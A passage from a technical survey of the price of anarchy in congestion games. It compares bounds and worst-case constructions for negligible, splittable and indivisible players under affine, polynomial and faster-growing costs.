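A planner would reserve the shared link for the large player, whose alternative has a higher cost, and send all the negligible traffic over its private link. The total cost is then 1 + 1.9 = 2.9. The ratio is about 1.341, slightly above 4/3.

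Suppose instead that the large player's unit were split among negligible players, like the other traffic. All of it would use the shared link, and 0.1 units of the other traffic would leave, for a total cost of 3.8. Merging the unit into one player raises the total cost to 3.89 and the unit's own cost from 1.9 to 1.99. The large player withdraws 0.1 units to lower the cost of the rest, but other traffic moves in until the shared link's cost per unit returns to 1.9. The player would do better to keep its whole unit on the shared link, but this is not a best reply, because with 0.9 units of other traffic there, it would gain by sending only 0.95.

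Cominetti and colleagues raise the ratio to 1.343 by adjusting the two constant costs. The ratio in the adjusted network stays above 4/3 even if 94 or more equal players replace the continuum of negligible players and share its demand.

### The extra term

To see where the extra cost comes from, we can add up the equilibrium inequalities of all the splittable players. For an equilibrium x and any feasible y,

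C(x) ≤ Σ_e [y_e·c_e(x_e) + c_e'(x_e)·Σ_i x_e^i·(y_e^i − x_e^i)].

The first term in the brackets is the one from the proof for negligible players. The second appears because each player's marginal cost includes the effect on its own load.

In the counterexample, let y be the planner's allocation. On the shared link, y·[c(x) − c(y)] is 1·(1.9 − 1) = 0.9, and the extra term is 0.9·(1 − 0.9) = 0.09. Their sum, 0.99, is the entire difference between 3.89 and 2.9. The error is 24.9 percent of the link's equilibrium cost of 3.61 without the extra term and 27.4 percent with it. For affine costs β is 25 percent, so the extra term is enough to violate the old bound.

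The extra term does no harm if every player has the same share of each link's load in both allocations. In that case, the term is negative wherever y is smaller than x, and where y is larger, the two parts of the error sum to at most zero because c is convex. But the shares differ in the counterexample, where the large player has 47 percent of the shared link's load at equilibrium and all of it in the planner's allocation.

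This also explains why the 2005 claim is true in some settings. When all players have the same demand, origin and destination, their shares are equal at equilibrium and can be equal at the optimum. Bhaskar and colleagues proved the claim for players of different sizes on series-parallel networks, using the different argument described earlier.

A bound for general networks has to allow for the worst possible shares. Player i contributes x^i·(y^i − x^i) to the extra term on a resource. For a given y^i this is largest when x^i is half of y^i, so it is at most (y^i)²/4. The squares of the players' loads sum to at most the square of the total load, and therefore

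c'(x)·Σ_i x^i·(y^i − x^i) ≤ c'(x)·y²/4.

The two sides are equal when one player puts the whole load y on the resource in the alternative allocation and y/2 at equilibrium, where it shares the resource only with negligible players.

For a class of cost functions and a number λ > 0, define ω(λ) as the supremum of

[y·(c(x) − λ·c(y)) + c'(x)·y²/4] / (x·c(x))

over all c in the class and all loads x and y, with 0/0 counted as 0. The sum of the equilibrium inequalities then gives C(x) ≤ λ·C(y) + ω(λ)·C(x). If ω(λ) is below 1,

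C(x) ≤ λ/(1 − ω(λ))·C(y).

Without the term c'(x)·y²/4, and with λ = 1, this reduces to the bound 1/(1 − β). Cominetti and colleagues set λ = 1 and built on a still-valid inequality from Roughgarden's 2005 paper. Harks made λ a free parameter. The bounds also hold when large and negligible players share a network, as when a navigation service routes its customers together and other drivers choose their own routes.

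### Affine costs

For c(x) = q·x + r and λ = 1, the constant r cancels in the numerator of ω and can only increase the denominator. With u = y/x, the ratio is therefore at most

u·(1 − u) + u²/4 = u − 3u²/4.

Its maximum is 1/3, at u = 2/3, so the price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 − 1/3) = 3/2.

The bound is lower when there are few players. If there are m of them, the load that the largest player does not carry cannot be spread infinitely thin. Cominetti and colleagues show that the extra term is then at most

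c'(x)·[y²/4 − (x − y/2)²/m].

For affine costs, this gives a bound of (3m + 1)/(2m + 2). The bound is 1 for a single player, who minimises total cost, and 7/6 for two. It reaches 4/3 at five players, so the 2005 claim holds for affine costs with up to five players on any network. The potential function for affine costs gives a weaker bound of 2m/(m + 1), which is already 4/3 for two players and tends to 2 as m grows.

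Convex costs that are close to affine have similar bounds. If the largest slope of each cost function is at most κ times its smallest slope, then ω(1) is at most κ/3 and the price of anarchy is at most 3/(3 − κ). This bound is 3 when κ = 2 and grows without limit as κ approaches 3.

When affine costs have no constant terms, negligible players reach the optimum, but large players who split their load may not. Cominetti and colleagues give an example with three links whose unit costs at load x are x, x and 2x. One player has 2 units to divide between the first two links, and another has 3 units to divide between the last two. The optimal loads are 2, 2 and 1, with a total cost of 10. Each link then has a unit cost of 2, so negligible players would have no reason to switch.

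The two large players instead put about 2.43 units on the middle link. Each considers only its own share of the congestion there, but all of the congestion on its private link. The total cost is about 10.48.

For these purely linear costs, Harks obtains a bound lower than 3/2 by choosing λ below 1. The ratio is u + u²/4 − λu², whose maximum is 1/(4λ − 1), so the bound is

λ·(4λ − 1)/(4λ − 2).

This expression is lowest at λ ≈ 0.854, where it equals 3/4 + √2/2 ≈ 1.457. For two players, the corresponding calculation gives about 1.161. If costs can have constant terms, λ must be at least 1, for the reason given in the discussion of smoothness. The expression increases with λ above 0.854, so λ = 1 is best and the bound remains 3/2.

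### Polynomial costs and the choice of λ

For c(x) = x^d, the ratio is

u + d·u²/4 − λ·u^(d+1).

With λ = 1, its maximum is 0.610 for d = 2 and 0.872 for d = 3, which gives bounds of 2.564 and 7.826. For d = 4 the maximum is about 1.13, which is above 1, so the method gives no bound. It also gives none for any higher degree.

A larger λ lowers ω(λ), and Harks uses this to get a finite bound for every degree. The improvement is small for quadratic costs, but for cubic costs the bound falls from 7.83 to 5.06. For degree d ≥ 4, Harks proves that the price of anarchy is at most (√d)^d. Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler had earlier shown that it grows no faster than a constant times 2^d·d^(d+1).

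The best λ can be found exactly. Let u* be the positive number for which u + d·u²/4 equals 1. Solving the quadratic equation gives

u* = 2/(1 + √(d + 1)).

Since ω(λ) is a maximum over all u, it is at least the value of the ratio at u*, which is 1 − λ·(u*)^(d+1). Rearranging shows that λ/(1 − ω(λ)) is at least 1/(u*)^(d+1), whatever λ we choose. This value is attained if the maximum lies at u*. Setting the derivative of the ratio to zero there gives

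λ = ((1 + √(d + 1))/2)^d / √(d + 1).

This is the only positive point where the derivative is zero, so it is the maximum. The best bound from this method is therefore

((1 + √(d + 1))/2)^(d+1).

This is the closed form in Roughgarden and Schoppmann (2015), *Local smoothness and the price of anarchy in splittable congestion games*. It holds for all polynomials of degree at most d with nonnegative coefficients when d is at least 2. The best λ is then at least 1 (about 1.08 for d = 2 and 1.69 for d = 3). For such λ, the ratio for each power of x is largest at some u ≤ 1, and lower powers give lower ratios at every u in that range. Adding lower-degree terms to a cost function therefore does not raise ω(λ). For d = 1 the best λ is 0.854, so the formula gives the value for purely linear costs, 1.457, rather than the 3/2 for affine costs.

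| Highest degree d | Splittable players, λ = 1 | Splittable players, best λ | Negligible players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 2.564 | 2.549 | 1.626 |
| 3 | 7.826 | 5.063 | 1.896 |
| 4 | none | 11.09 | 2.151 |
| 6 | none | 66.9 | 2.630 |
| 10 | none | 4,734 | 3.51 |

Harks's numerical values agree with the closed form, which grows faster than any exponential function of d. Roughgarden and Schoppmann use examples, described in the next section, to prove that no smaller bound is possible for sets of cost functions that meet mild conditions. These bounds hold for any network and any number of players; on parallel links, the bound of m also applies.

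### Market shares and the Herfindahl index

The term y²/4 covers the case where one player has the whole load y on a resource in the alternative allocation. If all players have the same origin and destination, we can rule this out by choosing how to divide y among them. Cominetti and colleagues divide each link's load in proportion to the players' demands, so that y^i = y·d_i/D, where d_i is player i's demand and D is total demand. This is feasible because every player can use the same routes. Total cost does not depend on the division, so y can still be optimal.

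The squares of the players' loads now sum to H·y², where

H = Σ_i (d_i/D)²

is the Herfindahl index, which the US Federal Trade Commission uses to assess how a merger would affect market concentration. The index is 1 for a monopoly and 1/m for m equal players, and approaches 0 when every player is small. The extra term is then at most H·c'(x)·y²/4. For affine costs and λ = 1, the ratio is at most u − u² + H·u²/4, whose maximum is 1/(4 − H). The price of anarchy is therefore at most

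(4 − H)/(3 − H).

If one player has half of the demand and negligible players have the rest, H is 1/4 and the bound is about 1.364. If the largest player's share shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows, H also shrinks towards zero, and the bound approaches the one for negligible players. For steeper costs, whether the bound is finite can depend on H. For example, with polynomials of degree 4 and λ = 1, two equal players have H = 1/2 and a bound of about 4.9.

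The bound is not exact. At H = 1 it is 3/2, although a monopolist minimises total cost. For m equal players with affine costs, Cominetti and colleagues find the exact worst case from the potential function:

4m²/((m + 1)·(3m − 1)).

With two equal players this is 16/15, or about 1.067, compared with a Herfindahl bound of 1.4. With ten, the values are about 1.254 and 1.345. The index limits a player's load in the alternative allocation but does not account for what the players' demands imply about their equilibrium shares. Cominetti and colleagues extend the bound to several origins and destinations if each player has the same market share between every pair, but leave the general case open.

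### Extra demand, tolls and partial control

With negligible players, the total cost at equilibrium is at most the minimum cost of serving twice the demand. Roughgarden and Tardos relied on an incorrect characterisation of the equilibrium when they argued that this also holds for splittable players.

A variation of the counterexample shows that no fixed increase in demand is enough. Suppose the shared link is free up to a load of 1 and costs 1 per unit beyond that. Players of negligible size have 0.95 units of traffic in total and can also use a free private link. A large player has 0.1 units and a private link that costs 2.

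In one equilibrium, all the negligible traffic uses the shared link. The large player fills the remaining 0.05 units of free capacity there and sends the other 0.05 over its private link, at a cost of 0.1. Putting its whole load on the shared link would also cost 0.1, and any other division would cost more. A planner could serve ten times the demand at zero cost by giving the large player the whole shared link and sending the negligible traffic over its free link.

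If the large player has a smaller load, the same argument works for any larger increase in demand. Cominetti and colleagues show that this can also happen with smooth, convex costs, and that doubling the demand can fail with polynomial costs of degree 26.

The same argument as for negligible players shows that a factor of 1 + ω(1) does suffice. For affine costs this factor is 4/3, compared with 5/4 for negligible players, but for some classes of convex costs ω(1) is infinite.

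Tolls can reduce the inefficiency by making an optimal allocation y an equilibrium. Player i pays a toll of c'(y)·(y − y^i) per unit on each resource, which is the cost that another unit from player i would impose on the others. With this toll, player i's marginal cost at y equals the planner's, but different players have to pay different tolls for the same resource.

Cominetti and colleagues also consider tolls that are the same for all players. For affine costs, a toll of q·y/2 per unit adds ½·q·y·(y − x) to the numerator of the ratio, making the numerator q·(xy/2 − y²/4). This is at most q·x²/4, so the bound falls from 3/2 to 4/3. Similar tolls lower the bound from 2.56 to 2 for quadratic costs and from 7.83 to 4.53 for cubic costs. Later work by Swamy and by Yang and Zhang shows that tolls common to all players can always make the optimum an equilibrium.

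A central authority can also route part of the load. In Harks's model, it controls a fraction α of the load and routes it in the same proportions as an optimal allocation. With affine costs and any number of large players, the bound falls steadily from 3/2 at α = 0 to about 1.32 at α = 1/2 and 1 at α = 1. If a single large player controls the remaining load, the total cost is at most (1 + α) times the minimum for any semi-convex costs. By contrast, Bonifaci and colleagues showed that if the remaining players are negligible, no strategy for the authority guarantees a constant bound for all costs, even with one origin and one destination.

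### Local smoothness

The proof of the bound λ/(1 − ω(λ)) uses little that is specific to load sharing. Roughgarden and Schoppmann state it for any game in which each player has a convex set of strategies and a differentiable cost. They call a game (λ, μ)-locally smooth with respect to an outcome y if, for every outcome x,

Σ_i [C_i(x) + ∇_i C_i(x)·(y^i − x^i)] ≤ λ·C(y) + μ·C(x).

Here ∇_i C_i(x) is the vector of derivatives of player i's cost with respect to its own strategy. The expression in brackets is a first-order estimate, at x, of player i's cost after switching to y^i.

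If x is an equilibrium, ∇_i C_i(x)·(y^i − x^i) is at least zero, by the equilibrium inequality. The left side of the condition is therefore at least C(x). If μ is below 1, it follows that C(x) ≤ λ/(1 − μ)·C(y). In a load-sharing game, the first-order estimates add up to

Σ_e [y_e·c_e(x_e) + c_e'(x_e)·Σ_i x_e^i·(y_e^i − x_e^i)],

so the game is locally smooth with μ = ω(λ).

The ordinary smoothness condition uses the player's actual cost after the whole switch. If each player's cost is convex in its own strategy, this cost is at least as high as the first-order estimate, so any λ and μ that satisfy the ordinary condition also satisfy the local one, but the reverse need not hold.

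The difference is large even for c(x) = x. A resource-by-resource proof of ordinary smoothness has to allow for a player who has no load on the resource in x and all of the load y in the alternative. After a full switch, that player would pay y·(x + y), so λ and μ must satisfy

xy + y² ≤ λ·y² + μ·x²

for all loads x and y. The best choice gives λ/(1 − μ) = (3 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.618. This is also the price of anarchy for indivisible players with unequal loads and affine costs. The ordinary argument considers only full switches, so it gains nothing from the players' ability to move their load in small steps. The local argument does, and its bound is 3/2.

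*Pathwise Smooth Splittable Congestion Games and Inefficiency* (Raimondo, 2019) treats both conditions as cases of a more general one, in which the derivative is averaged along a chosen path of strategies. For example, suppose a player moves a fraction s of the way from x^i to y^i, and we divide the resulting change in its cost by s. At s = 1, this quotient is the cost change in the ordinary condition, and as s approaches 0, it becomes the first-order term in the local condition. If the player's cost is convex in its own strategy, the quotient increases with s, so the local condition is the easiest of these to satisfy and gives the lowest bound.

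Researchers have also applied local smoothness outside load sharing. For instance, *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy for a More General Class* (2016) uses it for opinion formation games, in which players choose an opinion to express and are influenced by others in a network.

### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria

The bound from local smoothness also holds for every correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws an outcome x at random and tells each player its part x^i. Player i could respond by always moving a small fraction t of the way from x^i to y^i, which is feasible because the strategy set is convex. At a correlated equilibrium this does not lower the player's expected cost. Dividing the change in cost by t and letting t approach 0 gives

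E[∇_i C_i(x)·(y^i − x^i)] ≥ 0.

The rest of the proof is the same, with expected costs in place of costs.

This argument does not cover coarse correlated equilibria, because player i's deviation here depends on what the mediator told them, and a coarse correlated equilibrium only rules out gains from deviations that players commit to in advance.

With affine costs this makes no difference. Let x̄ be the average allocation in a coarse correlated equilibrium. If player i commits to its average division x̄^i, its expected cost depends only on the average loads of the others, and equals C_i(x̄). Its expected cost at the coarse correlated equilibrium is

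C_i(x̄) + Σ_e q_e·[Var(x_e^i) + Cov(x_e^i, x_e − x_e^i)].

Since committing does not help, the sum over resources is at most zero. Adding these sums over all players gives Σ_e q_e·Var(x_e) ≤ 0, so the total load is constant on every resource whose cost rises with load. Each player's sum is then exactly zero, so x̄ is an equilibrium with the same total cost. The 3/2 bound for affine costs therefore extends to coarse correlated equilibria and to the long-run average cost of players whose regret vanishes.

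With steeper costs, coarse correlated equilibria can be much worse. Suppose two players each have one unit to divide between two identical links with cost x⁴. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, both players split their load equally. Each player's cost is then 1, and the total cost of 2 is the minimum.

Now suppose a mediator tells each player to put its whole unit on one link. With probability 1/10 the mediator sends both players to the same link, and otherwise it sends them to different links. In either case, a fair coin decides which link each player gets. Each player's cost is 2⁴ = 16 when they share a link and 1 when they do not, so the expected cost per player is 2.5.

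If a player instead commits to a division in advance, the other player's unit is equally likely to be on either link. The best division is then half and half, by symmetry and convexity, and it costs

½·1.5⁴ + ½·0.5⁴ = 2.5625.

Following the mediator is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, with an expected total cost 2.5 times the minimum. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to use one link would gain by shifting a little of its load to the other.

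For two players whose costs are multiples of x⁴, the extra term c'(x)·[y²/4 − (x − y/2)²/2] and λ = 4/3 give a bound of about 1.97 that holds for every correlated equilibrium. The coarse correlated equilibrium in the example exceeds this bound. Any ordinary smoothness bound must also cover that equilibrium, so it cannot be below 2.5 for these games, which means it cannot give their exact price of anarchy.

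Nguyen (2017), in *Game Efficiency through Linear Programming Duality*, claims that the same bound does hold for coarse correlated equilibria. The theorem's condition, called dual smoothness, is local smoothness written for a single resource. But the proof treats a condition on expected marginal costs as the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium. The usual definition, which Nguyen gives earlier in the paper, does not imply that condition. The two-player example satisfies the usual definition but violates the bound, so the theorem does not hold under that definition.

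## Constructed worst cases and the comparison between kinds of player

An upper bound on the price of anarchy covers every game in a class. If some game in the class has a ratio equal to the bound, or a sequence of games in the class has ratios approaching it, the bound can be improved only by narrowing the class. The upper-bound proofs help in finding such games, because a game attains the bound only if every inequality in the proof holds with equality.

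### Negligible players: two links are enough

The two links that define the anarchy value α, one with cost c and the other with the constant cost c(v), also provide the lower bound. For any cost function c and any demand v with c(v) > 0, their total cost at equilibrium is v·c(v). If a planner leaves only x units on the first link, the total is

x·c(x) + (v − x)·c(v) = v·c(v) − x·(c(v) − c(x)).

Dividing by v·c(v) gives 1 minus the ratio whose supremum defines β. The worst choice of c, v and x therefore gives a price of anarchy of at least 1/(1 − β), which is also the upper bound. Pigou's example is the case c(x) = x with v = 1.

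Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, concluded that simple networks always give the worst cases. If the class of costs includes the constants, neither complicated networks nor many origins and destinations can raise the price of anarchy above its value on two links. Restricting the shape of the network does not lower it, as long as two parallel links remain possible. The result concerns the worst case over a class, and many networks have lower ratios. Roughgarden assumed semi-convex costs and left the question open for other costs. The proof with β and the two-link example above do not use that assumption, so together they settle the question for continuous, nondecreasing costs when constants are available.

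Without constant costs, many parallel links can do the work of one constant link. Suppose one unit of load can use a link with cost x or any of m links with cost 1 + x. At equilibrium it all uses the first link. The planner spreads part of it thinly over the others, and the ratio is

4(m + 1)/(3m + 4).

This is 8/7 for m = 1 and about 1.29 for m = 10, and it approaches 4/3.

If 1 + x is the only cost available, parallel links are all identical and the equilibrium is optimal. But a chain of k such links costs k(1 + x). If k − 1 units of load can use either a single link or many parallel chains, all of it uses the single link at equilibrium, because that link then costs k, the same as an empty chain. As the number of chains grows, the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost approaches 4k/(3k + 1), which is close to 4/3 for long chains. Roughgarden proves that parallel chains are enough to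 approach the bound 1/(1 − β) for any class of semi-convex costs in which some cost is positive at zero load. If every cost is zero at zero load, the price of anarchy can be lower than this bound. For purely linear costs, it is 1.

The chains matter for queues. A queue with capacity u has delay 1/(u − x), which starts at 1/u, so a single fast queue cannot stand in for a slow constant link. If every queue has capacity at least u and total traffic is at most R < u, the price of anarchy is

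½·(1 + √(u/(u − R))).

In a talk, Roughgarden gave the rule of thumb that 10 percent extra capacity limits the ratio to 2. The formula gives 2.16 for 10 percent and exactly 2 for 12.5 percent.

Cheng and Jiang recover the exact values for polynomials differently, by applying their lower bound on the cost of an approximate equilibrium to an optimal allocation.

### Indivisible players: a game with ratio 5/2

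For indivisible players of equal size with affine costs, the price of anarchy is 4/3 on parallel links and 5/2 in general, so two links are not enough to produce the worst case. The three-player game with ratio 5/2 mentioned earlier has six resources, each with cost x. Roughgarden traces this game to Christodoulou and Koutsoupias.

| Player | Good option | Bad option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | u0, v0 | u1, v1, v2 |
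| 1 | u1, v1 | u2, v2, v0 |
| 2 | u2, v2 | u0, v0, v1 |

If all three choose their good options, every resource has one user and each player's cost is 1 + 1 = 2. If all choose their bad options, each u has one user and each v has two, so each player's cost is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A player who switches back alone becomes the second user of a u and the third user of a v, so their cost is still 2 + 3 = 5. No player gains by switching alone, so the bad outcome is an equilibrium.

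The proof of the 5/2 bound relies on the inequality y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)·y² + (1/3)·z², where y is the number of players using a resource at the optimum and z is the number at equilibrium. Apart from y = z = 0, equality holds only when y = 1 and z is 1 or 2. Each u has y = 1 and z = 1, and each v has y = 1 and z = 2.

The ratio requires both groups of resources. With only the u's, both outcomes would have the same cost. With only the v's, a player's cost would be 4 in the bad outcome and 3 after switching back, so it would switch. In the full game, switching back lowers a player's cost on the v's by 1 but raises it on the u's by 1, leaving its total cost unchanged.

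This tie occurs in every game that exactly attains a smoothness bound. Every line of the three-line proof is then an equality, so each player's cost at equilibrium equals its cost after switching alone to its part of the optimum. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) concludes that such equilibria are likely to be rare, and that players may avoid them by randomising among their lowest-cost options. Piliouras and colleagues expect that games built to attain the bound will share the instability of the 5/2 game.

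A small change to the game removes the tie and only slightly lowers the ratio. If each u has cost (1 + δ)x, a player's cost is 5 + δ in the bad outcome and 5 + 2δ after switching back, and the ratio is (5 + δ)/(2 + δ). Staying is now the best choice as long as the other two players' switching probabilities sum to less than δ/(2 + δ). For δ = 0.1, the ratio is 2.43 and this threshold is about 5 percent. For δ = 1, the ratio is 2 and the threshold is one third. The exact worst case is therefore fragile, but the game can have an equilibrium that withstands small disturbances and has twice the minimum cost.

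### Two cycles for every class of cost functions

Roughgarden's proof that smoothness bounds are exact for equal, indivisible players starts from the condition that λ and μ have to satisfy on a single resource:

y·c(x + 1) ≤ λ·y·c(y) + μ·x·c(x).

For a fixed cost c and fixed loads x and y, this is a linear condition on λ and μ, so it rules out all points (λ, μ) on one side of a line. With c(x) = x and at most two users per resource, only the conditions λ ≥ 1, λ + μ ≥ 2 and λ + 4μ ≥ 3 matter. The bound λ/(1 − μ) is lowest where the lines for the last two conditions cross, at λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. These two lines correspond to the u's and the v's.

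The general construction works the same way. With finitely many positive costs and a cap on the load, the lowest bound usually lies where two lines cross. Each line gives a cost function, an equilibrium load x and an optimal load y. For each line, we arrange the same number of resources with that cost function in a cycle. On each cycle, a player's bad option uses x consecutive resources and its good option uses y others. Multiplying the costs on each cycle by a suitable constant makes every player indifferent between its two options at the bad outcome.

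The bad outcome is then an equilibrium, and its total cost equals the sum of the costs each player would have if that player alone switched. Because both conditions hold with equality, this sum also equals λ times the cost of the good outcome plus μ times the cost of the bad one. The ratio of the bad outcome's cost to the good one's is therefore exactly λ/(1 − μ). For an infinite set of costs or unlimited loads, Roughgarden uses a sequence of such games whose ratios approach the bound.

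With quadratic costs, the optimal load is 1 on both cycles and the equilibrium loads are 2 and 3. The game has four players and two cycles of four resources, with costs 11x² and x². A player's good option uses one resource from each cycle and costs 11 + 1 = 12 when everyone chooses well. In the bad outcome, the player uses two resources of the first cycle and three of the second, and pays

2·(11·4) + 3·9 = 115.

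Switching back alone costs 11·9 + 16, which is also 115. The ratio is 115/12, or about 9.58.

Pure equilibria already attain the smoothness bound, so mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria have the same worst-case ratio as pure ones for each class of costs. They can still be worse than pure equilibria in restricted settings, such as the six-server game described earlier.

A road network can reproduce the two cycles if some of its links are free. The players in these games have different options, but the ratio can be as high when they all have the same ones. In *Weighted Congestion Games*, Bhawalkar, Gairing and Roughgarden construct such games, and the ratio approaches the same bound as the number of players grows. Networks are more restrictive than general sets of resources, but Hao and Michini (2023), in *Inefficiency of pure Nash equilibria in network congestion games*, find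 that for polynomial costs a common origin and destination makes little difference there either. The low ratio on parallel links comes from the simple structure of the options, not from players sharing them.

### Indivisible players with unequal loads

When players have unequal loads, a player who switches may add much more than one unit to a resource. The condition on λ and μ becomes

y·c(x + y) ≤ λ·y·c(y) + μ·x·c(x)

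for all real loads x ≥ 0 and y > 0. It allows for one player who brings the whole load y. Bhawalkar and colleagues prove that the resulting bound is exact for every class that contains c(rx) for each of its costs c and each r > 0. In their general construction, the resources form a binary tree with an extra resource below each leaf. Each player chooses between one resource and those directly below it. At equilibrium, all players use their upper options, although the lower ones would cost less if everyone used them.

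For polynomials of degree at most d with nonnegative coefficients, the price of anarchy is φ^(d+1), where φ is the positive solution of

(φ + 1)^d = φ^(d+1).

For affine costs, φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and the price of anarchy is about 2.618. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein found this value, and Aland and colleagues found the values for higher degrees. Bhawalkar and colleagues add that games on parallel links can approach these values, even though every player can use every link.

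The links in these worst cases form levels, each with α times as many links as the level above it. In the good outcome, each player is alone on a link. At equilibrium, every player is one level higher and shares a link with α − 1 others. On the intermediate levels, a link that carries load w in the good outcome carries φw at equilibrium.

If that player returns to its own link, the load there rises to (φ + 1)w, and the unit cost is multiplied by ((φ + 1)/φ)^d, which equals φ. The unit cost at equilibrium is φ times as high on each level as on the level below, so the player gains nothing by returning. Each intermediate link has φ^(d+1) times its cost in the good outcome. With k levels of players, the ratio for the whole game is

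k·φ^(d+1)/(k − 1 + φ^(d+1)).

The ratio approaches its limit slowly, so getting close to it takes very large games. For affine costs, the construction needs α to be at least 7. With ten levels of players and about 330 million links, the ratio is still only 2.25.

Small games with unequal loads have their own worst cases. *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* (2022) gives the exact price of anarchy for two-player games with affine costs as a function of the two loads. Some of the worst cases occur when the loads differ only slightly. If the players choose one after the other, the price of anarchy is lower in every case, but the advantage disappears as the difference between the loads grows.

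### Large players who split their load

Roughgarden and Schoppmann show that the bound from local smoothness is exact when the allowed costs meet a few mild conditions. A game attains the bound only if the extra term in the equilibrium inequality is as large as possible on every resource that contributes to it. On each such resource, one player must carry the whole load in the optimum and half that amount at equilibrium, while each other player's load is negligible. The total load must also be at the level where the bound is tight.

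A game with many symmetric players satisfies all these requirements in the limit, although they seem to conflict because they make the same player large on one resource and negligible on others. Suppose there are n players and n resources with cost x³. Each player has one unit of load and a resource of its own. It can also send any part of its load over a pair of other players' resources, which adds that part to the load on both.

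The minimum total cost is n, with every player on its own resource. When n is large, each player at equilibrium keeps half a unit on its own resource and spreads the other half thinly over all the available pairs. Every half unit sent away counts on two resources, so each resource receives one unit from other players and has a total load of 3/2. A player's marginal cost on its own resource is

(3/2)³ + ½·3·(3/2)² = 6.75.

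On a pair it is 2·(3/2)³, also 6.75, because the player's own load there is negligible. As the number of players grows, the ratio approaches (3/2)⁴, or about 5.063, which is the upper bound for cubic costs. The ratio is 3.57 with 10 players and 4.87 with 100.

For cost x^d, the alternative should use √(d + 1) times as many resources as the player's own option, or twice as many for cubic costs. For other degrees, we can approximate this factor by giving each player several resources of its own. The equilibrium load is then (1 + √(d + 1))/2 times the optimal load, and raising this ratio to the power d + 1 gives the upper-bound formula.

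Reaching the affine bound of 3/2 also requires constant costs. In the construction, each large player's own option uses three resources with cost x, and each of its alternatives uses four resources belonging to others. Every resource also carries 1/3 of a unit of negligible players, who could instead use a private link with constant cost 3/2. At equilibrium, a resource carries 1/2 from its owner, 2/3 from other large players and 1/3 from negligible ones, for a total of 3/2. The owner's marginal cost is 3·(3/2 + 1/2) = 6 on its own option and 4·(3/2) = 6 on an alternative. The negligible players are indifferent because both their options cost 3/2. The total cost per resource is 9/4. A planner would send the large players to their own resources and the negligible ones to their private links, for a total of 1 + 1/2 = 3/2 per resource. The ratio is therefore 3/2 in the limit.

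Such constructions rely on the allowed costs including rescaled versions a·c(bx) of each cost c, so that the required loads and marginal costs can match across resources. Polynomials with nonnegative coefficients allow this rescaling.

### The worst ratios compared

The table gives the exact price of anarchy for polynomials with nonnegative coefficients. Aland and colleagues computed the values for equal indivisible players in *Exact Price of Anarchy for Polynomial Congestion Games*.

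| Highest degree | Negligible players | Splittable players | Indivisible players, equal loads | Indivisible players, unequal loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.333 | 1.500 | 2.500 | 2.618 |
| 2 | 1.626 | 2.549 | 9.583 | 9.909 |
| 3 | 1.896 | 5.063 | 41.54 | 47.82 |
| 4 | 2.151 | 11.09 | 267.6 | 277.0 |

Part of this order follows from the definitions. Negligible players are the limit of splittable players as their loads shrink, and equal loads are a special case of unequal loads. Splittable players also cannot have a higher worst ratio than indivisible players with unequal loads, because with these costs, any λ and μ that satisfy the condition for full switches on each resource also satisfy the weaker condition for small switches.

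The constructions show why the gap between splittable and indivisible players is so large. In each one, a player has an option that would be better for everyone, and the equilibrium lasts only if that option is too crowded for the player to switch back. Suppose costs are cubic and the optimal load on each resource is 1. A splittable player can return a little of its load at a time, and a load of 3/2 is enough to stop it from returning more than half. An indivisible player has to consider the cost after its whole load has arrived. With unequal loads, the equilibrium load can then be φ ≈ 2.63 times the optimal load. The total cost on a resource rises with the fourth power of the load, so load ratios of 1.5 and 2.63 become cost ratios of 5.06 and 47.8.

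Equal indivisible players cannot produce a load of 2.63 when the optimal load is 1. Their worst case combines resources with two and three users, which gives a slightly lower ratio. Negligible players add nothing to an option's load when they return to it, so only its current cost deters them. Their worst cases need an alternative whose cost is constant or nearly so, as in Pigou's example.

The differences grow quickly with the degree. At degree 10, the worst ratio is about 3.5 for negligible players, 4,734 for splittable players and 120 million for indivisible players with unequal loads. This order holds for worst cases over all games, but it can reverse in a particular game, as it does in some cases of the capacity and demand examples above.

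### Costs that grow faster than any polynomial

No finite bound covers polynomials of every degree, so the price of anarchy might also be unbounded for a single cost function that grows faster than every polynomial. In *The Price of Anarchy is Unbounded for Congestion Games*, Kannan, Busch and Spirakis (2013) prove this for indivisible players with such costs, including 2^x and the slower-growing x^(log x). The ratio can grow without limit as players are added, even if the resources and the size of each player stay fixed.

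Three resources with cost 2^x are enough to show this. Suppose there are three groups of m players, each with a different resource as its good option and the other two resources as its bad option. If everyone chooses the bad option, each resource has 2m users and each player's cost is 2·2^(2m) = 2^(2m+1). A player who switches to the good option would have the same cost, so this is an equilibrium. If everyone chooses the good option, each player's cost is only 2^m. The price of anarchy is therefore at least 2^(m+1), which is 4 with three players and 2,048 with thirty.

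Negligible players face the same problem if constant costs are allowed, although the ratio grows more slowly. With demand v and two links, one with cost 2^x and the other with constant cost 2^v, the ratio is about 2.6 at v = 10 and 13 at v = 100.

If no polynomial bounds a nondecreasing cost c from above, two-link examples using c and a constant cost can make the price of anarchy arbitrarily high. For every K, there is a load v at which c(v) is more than K times c(0.99v). Otherwise, beyond some load, each increase of about 1 percent would multiply the cost by at most K, so c could grow no faster than some power of the load. With demand v and two links, one with cost c and the other with constant cost c(v), a planner can move 1 percent of the load to the constant link and, for large K, remove nearly all the cost for the other 99 percent. The ratio is then close to 100, and repeating the argument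 with a smaller percentage gives an even higher ratio.

Kannan and colleagues also state that the ratio is bounded, whatever the number of players, if a polynomial bounds the cost from above. This is true for their examples, such as polynomials multiplied by powers of log x, but not for all nondecreasing costs. One counterexample is the cost c(x) equal to the largest number no greater than x in the sequence 1, 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, …, where each number from 4 onwards is the square of the one before. This cost never exceeds x, but its jumps become increasingly large.

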